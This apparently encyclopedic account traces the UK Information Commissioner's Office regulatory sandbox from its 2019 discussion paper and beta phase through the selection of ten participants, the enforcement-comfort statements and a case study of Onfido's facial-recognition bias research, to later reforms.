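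The ICO also hoped that the sandbox would help organisations outside it. Under the GDPR, trade associations can draw up codes of conduct that explain how the law applies in their sector, and the ICO suggested that sandbox projects could test approaches for these codes. Michele Voznick, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, which publishes Out-Law, wanted the ICO to include the lessons in its GDPR guidance as well. Otherwise the benefits of a publicly run scheme would go mainly to the few organisations with a place in it.

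### The discussion paper and the winter meetings

The ICO had promised a detailed proposal for late 2018 and published it as a discussion paper on 30 January 2019. The paper covered the whole process, from first contact with the ICO to application, entry and exit. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth (2019), the law firm that houses CIPL, the ICO would publish full details by the end of March, open applications towards the end of April, and run the trial from July 2019 to September 2020. The trial would therefore last more than fourteen months, rather than the year planned in November.

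Alongside the paper, the ICO launched a voluntary, non-binding "intention to apply" survey, where organisations could describe a product they might bring to the sandbox. As Taylor (2019) explained in *ICO regulatory sandbox*, the ICO wanted to know how many applications to expect and what kind, so that it could plan its staffing. It could not have learned this from the call for views, since supporting a free service is much easier than preparing a project for one.

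The ICO held a workshop in London on 6 February, a week after publishing the discussion paper. It was fully booked, and the ICO invited emailed comments from anyone who could not attend. On 19 February, senior ICO staff spent a full day with more than 35 CIPL members, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL issues white paper on the regulatory sandbox following joint roundtable* (2019). CIPL had proposed a roundtable in its October submission. medConfidential had also offered to stay involved, but the ICO wrote the discussion paper for potential participants, and CIPL's roundtable was for its own members.

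The projects suggested at the roundtable included airport biometric checks, the electronic tagging of offenders, personalised medicine and "supermarket trolley assessment". CIPL's white paper of 8 March also listed more concerns than its October submission. It said that companies might waste money preparing an application that failed, and that the regulator might lack the technical knowledge to understand a product or ask for unrealistic changes to it. CIPL thought companies could fairly ask, "What's in it for us?", and that some might not want to be "guinea pigs".

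It is hard to say how much these meetings changed. The ICO states in its 2021 review that its team used the feedback to create the trial's procedures, but gives no examples. The clearest difference between the November plan and the final scheme is the reassurance offered to participants. In November the ICO was still considering letters of comfort and had ruled out positive assurances. By the launch it had decided to give participants a statement of comfort from enforcement on entry, described in Inside Global Tech's *ICO opens beta phase of privacy regulatory sandbox* (2019), and to let them request a statement of regulatory comfort on exit.

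Both statements moved the scheme towards what CIPL wanted. In its March white paper, CIPL had named a "regulatory comfort" letter as the preferred outcome of a sandbox project. The roundtable did not necessarily produce the change, because the ICO and CIPL already held similar views before they met. The ICO had listed letters of comfort as an option in its first survey, and CIPL remarked in the white paper that the January discussion paper "largely matches" its own approach.

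The ICO opened applications on 29 March, about a month earlier than it had planned in January.

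## The first call for applications and the beta phase

Applicants had eight weeks, until noon on 24 May 2019, to apply for about ten places in the trial round, which the ICO called the beta phase.

### What the ICO was looking for

In its launch announcement, the ICO required products to be innovative and to offer a potential "demonstrable benefit to the public". Staff would judge that benefit by its breadth (how many people gained) and its depth (how much they gained). In guidance written after the beta phase, the ICO explained that a significant difference to a few people counts as much as a small difference to many. Under the final wording, a project did not have to benefit the people whose data it used, a point the November plan had left unclear.

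The announcement did not include "fitness to participate", the third criterion in the November plan. The ICO wrote that it expected many of the products to be in areas of "genuine uncertainty about what compliance looks like". In its 2021 review, the ICO listed such uncertainty as a core criterion, which required a project to fall in a challenging or "grey area" of the law.

The ICO also wanted applicants to bring particular kinds of problem. Inside Privacy (2019) listed seven:

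- using personal data in emerging technology, such as biometrics, facial recognition, wearable devices and the internet of things
- complex data sharing
- explaining the use of data clearly enough to earn public trust
- perceived limits in the law on automated decisions, big data, machine learning and AI, or poor understanding of that law
- using existing data for new purposes, or keeping it for longer
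- building in data protection by design when the costs and difficulties may not be clear until testing
- keeping data secure, and spotting breaches, in complex systems

The ICO made this list broad enough that it would cover nearly all projects involving new uses of personal data, because it did not want to limit demand in a trial round.

### Selection

The survey it opened in January had given the ICO some idea of who would apply. According to DataIQ's *ICO reveals regulatory sandbox as beta phase opens*, about half the responses came from micro-organisations and a quarter from larger bodies. Healthcare and patient administration was the largest sector, with about a sixth of the responses.

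While applications were open, the sandbox team answered questions by phone and email and ran workshops at the ICO's annual conference in Manchester. Taylor advised applicants to explain in plain language what was new about their product and to support claims about its benefits with evidence. After the deadline, the team scored each application against the criteria and drew up a shortlist, and an internal panel made the final decisions.

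The ICO's scoring grid, *Sandbox assessment criteria indicators*, dates from after the beta phase, and the 2019 version may have differed. Staff use it to give marks from 1 to 4 for innovation, public benefit and the viability of the applicant's plan. A product that clearly reworks an existing approach gets 1 for innovation, and one likely to be "transformative" gets 4. The ICO automatically rejects any application that gets 1 for either innovation or public benefit.

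On 29 July 2019 the ICO announced that it had selected ten projects from 64 applications. Its 2021 review put the number at 65, without explaining the difference. Either count gives an acceptance rate between 15% and 16%, less than half the FCA's rate of 34% for its first two cohorts. The ICO had settled on about ten places before it saw any applications, so the low rate reflects its capacity at least as much as the quality of the applications. Taylor's first impression was that many applications were viable.

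The ten participants were:

- **FutureFlow:** a platform for tracing financial crime across institutions without relying heavily on personal data.
- **Greater London Authority:** combined analysis of health, social and crime data to help reduce violence.
- **Heathrow Airport:** optional facial recognition at check-in, bag drop and boarding.
- **Jisc:** a code of practice for universities and colleges that use data on student activity to improve support services.
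- **Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government:** matched records from several public bodies, to understand private renting in Blackpool.
- **NHS Digital:** a central system for managing patients' consent to the use of their records in research.
- **Novartis:** voice technology for patient care.
- **Onfido:** research into bias in facial identity checks.
- **Tonic Analytics:** data analysis for road safety and crime detection, under a programme sponsored by police chiefs and Highways England.
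- **TrustElevate:** age checks and verified parental consent for under-16s.

At least half of the organisations selected were large companies or public bodies, although about half the early interest expressed in a survey had come from micro-organisations. An airport or a health service can easily show that its product would reach many people, which may have helped. But survey respondents did not necessarily apply, and without a breakdown of the 64 applicants by size, it is impossible to tell whether small organisations were less likely to be selected. The ICO did not name the unsuccessful applicants in its announcement.

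### What participants signed and received

Each participant signed terms and conditions, received a scoping visit from the sandbox team, and then agreed a bespoke plan with the team. Hulme (2020), the ICO's director of regulatory assurance, dated the start of the beta phase to September 2019 in *Combining privacy and innovation*, so selection and planning had taken most of the summer.

Hogan Lovells reported that the help on offer included concept design, informal supervision of tests and drop-in workshops. ICO staff also gave informal steers, but the housing ministry instead received a checklist of data protection considerations that the ICO hoped other data-sharing pilots could use.

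On entry, the ICO gave each participant "comfort from enforcement", a statement that it would not take immediate enforcement action over an inadvertent breach caused by developing the product in the sandbox. The ICO (2020) set out the conditions in a letter of 23 November 2020 to the Gambling Commission, a participant in the next round. The 2019 letters may have been worded differently.

In the 2020 letter, the ICO promised to discuss any breach with the participant and establish the facts before deciding whether to act. This added little, because the ICO's general enforcement policy already provided for such discussions. The more valuable assurance was that the ICO "would not expect to take any formal enforcement action" if the participant reported the breach immediately, stopped the processing concerned, and dealt with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily. The participant also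 had to keep up a productive dialogue with the ICO and comply with the terms.

The letter offered an expectation rather than a firm commitment, and it did not define "inadvertently". It was therefore unclear whether the word covered a company that knew the law was uncertain, ran a test in good faith, and turned out to have broken the law. Projects from a "grey area" are most likely to go wrong in this way, and CIPL had asked the ICO to give companies the benefit of the doubt in such cases.

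The ICO partly addressed this in a later template for its entry letters, where it wrote that enforcement was "unlikely to be appropriate" if a participant met the three conditions, had tried to identify and reduce the risks, and had acted on the ICO's steers. A company that followed the ICO's advice in a grey area would therefore have a good case for leniency. The change also put pressure on participants to follow steers that were formally optional.

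Neither version protected a participant from other regulators or from claims by its customers. Participants still had to report serious data breaches within 72 hours, according to the ICO's *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful*, another guidance page from after the beta phase. ICO staff would not look for faults elsewhere in a participant's organisation, but they would tell the participant to report any reportable breach they came across.

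The 2020 terms also required each participant to have an exit plan for closing its project at any point with as little harm as possible to the people whose data it used. The ICO could require arrangements to compensate those people for losses from a test. Either side could end the arrangement on two weeks' notice. A participant needed the ICO's written consent before telling outsiders, including customers, that it was in the sandbox.

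On leaving the sandbox, a participant could ask the ICO for a statement of regulatory comfort, confirming that, on the information provided in the sandbox, the ICO had found no indication that the product would infringe data protection law. This is very close to the "negative confirmation" in the ICO's first survey. Out-Law had reported the ICO's refusal in November 2018 to give "positive assurances". The statement was just about consistent with that refusal, since finding no sign of a breach is different from finding that a product complies. It could not cover facts the participant had left out, or later changes to the product. In the 2020 terms, the ICO warned that its feedback was not a full audit and would not identify every risk.

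The ICO's published conclusions were sometimes more positive than this formula. Based on the information it saw in the sandbox, the ICO found it "likely" that FutureFlow's platform processed transaction data securely and without breaching the law. But in the 2021 review it added that prospective partners could be confident that "FutureFlow's operating model is compliant with UK data protection legislation", leaving out both the "likely" and the limit to what it had seen. The ICO later told participants not to promote their products as "ICO-approved", but a partner could easily read the review as approval.

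### Onfido and bias in facial recognition

Onfido checks people's identities online for businesses such as banks. A customer opening an account sends a selfie and a photo of an identity document, and Onfido's software estimates whether the document is genuine and whether the two faces match. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) on the project, Onfido recognised that its facial recognition probably did not work equally well for everyone. If the software fails to match someone's face, the bank will probably turn them away, at least until it has made further checks.

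To measure the bias, Onfido had to compare results across groups of faces, which meant labelling images in ways that could reveal people's ethnicity. The GDPR gives information about ethnicity extra protection as "special category" data, and Onfido was unsure which legal rules would allow it to use such data to make its product fairer.

The ICO accepted Onfido on 1 July 2019, and a case officer visited on 30 July. The plan, approved on 9 September, had five stages: label a set of images, measure the software's performance on each group, try different ways of training it, test the result on a fresh set of images, and keep monitoring. Onfido used the country that issued the identity document as its first label, so it would label someone with a French document as French or European. This is a crude stand-in for ethnicity, since a French citizen may have ancestors from anywhere. Onfido told the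 ICO it intended to use finer categories later.

The legal work was broader than planned. At a workshop in December 2019, the ICO and Onfido discussed whether Onfido was a controller, which decides how and why to use personal data, or a processor, which handles data on someone else's instructions. The ICO thought Onfido was a processor when it checked a customer for a bank, but probably became a controller when it pooled images from many clients to train its software. As a controller, Onfido would need its own legal grounds for using the images and would have its own duties to the people in them.

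ICO staff then gave advice about those grounds. They thought Onfido could probably rely on its "legitimate interests" for the training, provided it weighed them against the interests of the people affected. They also thought the facial data was probably not special category data during training, because Onfido was not using it to identify anyone, but that the ethnicity labels probably were. For the labels, the ICO pointed to a provision in the Data Protection Act 2018 that allows such data to be processed to monitor equality of treatment. The provision did not cover decisions about particular people or processing likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and Onfido had to exclude anyone who objected.

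People can object to processing only if they know about it, and informing them was the weakest part of the arrangement. Many of Onfido's clients put its image-capture tool into their own apps without showing Onfido's name. Onfido required clients by contract to tell their customers how it used the data, and reminded them in its technical documents. It also published a privacy notice on its own website, though a bank customer who had never heard of Onfido would have had little reason to look there. The ICO accepted these measures as a "substantial effort" and suggested nothing further, but said it was still developing its thinking on privacy notices in complicated AI supply chains.

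Onfido published a research paper on its methods in February 2020 and completed its sandbox plan in August. The ICO concluded that Onfido appeared "likely" to have complied with its obligations as a controller in the bias research, while "reportedly" reducing the bias significantly. The finding that the bias fell is Onfido's own, and the exit report includes no error rates for the different groups. The ICO was judging the legality of the research, and its conclusion was firmer than the "no indication" formula required.

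### Delays, criticism and changes

The ICO had expected each participant to stay for no more than 12 months. The COVID-19 pandemic began about six months into the work and delayed both the ICO and the participants. Nine of the ten participants left between June 2020 and March 2021, so the last of them finished six months after the beta phase was due to end in September 2020. The 2021 review does not identify the tenth. Novartis changed its project because of the pandemic and offered its product to the NHS without the voice function, although it still used the sandbox to work through the data protection questions about voice.

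Much of the ICO's work involved more basic questions than the grey areas of data protection law. Some participants did not understand the difference between a controller and a processor. Others assumed that encrypting or hashing data (turning it into a code) made it anonymous, even though an organisation that keeps the key can still identify people. Onfido's case shows that it can be difficult to decide whether an organisation is a controller or a processor, but the point about encryption is elementary. The ICO had chosen projects for being innovative and useful to the public, which does not guarantee that an organisation knows the law. It later tried to clear up such misunderstandings before participants joined or soon afterwards.

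Applicants generally found ICO staff helpful but criticised the application form for giving too little guidance on length and content. Some wanted the ICO to screen organisations before they put a lot of work into a full application that might fail. CIPL had raised the same concern before the launch, and with about ten places for 64 applicants, most applications had to be rejected.

The ICO responded by adding an expression-of-interest stage. Staff now review short proposals and call the organisations behind the promising ones, and an organisation sees the full application form only after a successful call. When the sandbox reopened in November 2020, the ICO also narrowed its focus to children's online privacy and data sharing. It added privacy-enhancing technologies and distributed ledgers (shared databases of the kind behind cryptocurrencies) in August 2021.

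The ICO replaced the fixed cohort with the rolling entry it had preferred in 2018, so that a new project could start when staff had time for it. By November 2021, it had accepted eight more organisations, including the Gambling Commission and the age-estimation company Yoti. Rolling entry made better use of staff time but did not increase the number of staff, and some successful applicants could still be put on a waiting list.

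In the review, the ICO reported that it had "consistently recorded satisfaction levels of 90%" among participants, but did not explain how it had calculated the figure. With so few participants, one unhappy organisation could have moved it by several points. Participants also had reason to respond favourably, since they had all received free help from a regulator they would have to deal with again. The ICO also claimed that its sandbox had helped to inspire others in France and Norway, citing a February 2021 post on the blog of CIPL's law firm, Hunton. The order of events fits the claim, but statements from the French and Norwegian regulators would be better evidence.

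*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic paper about sandboxes in general, cites evidence that investment in financial technology tends to rise where a regulator introduces a sandbox. But it notes that sandboxes directly help only the organisations that take part. By that standard, the ICO's beta phase directly helped ten organisations, and its wider value depended on what the ICO passed on to others. Some lessons were passed on through a template Jisc produced to help universities assess the risks of analysing student data, and through the ICO's guidance on AI, which drew on what the ICO learned from Onfido.

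In July 2026, the ICO promised to make the sandbox "run faster, with clearer outputs and conclusions" for participants, UKTN reported.
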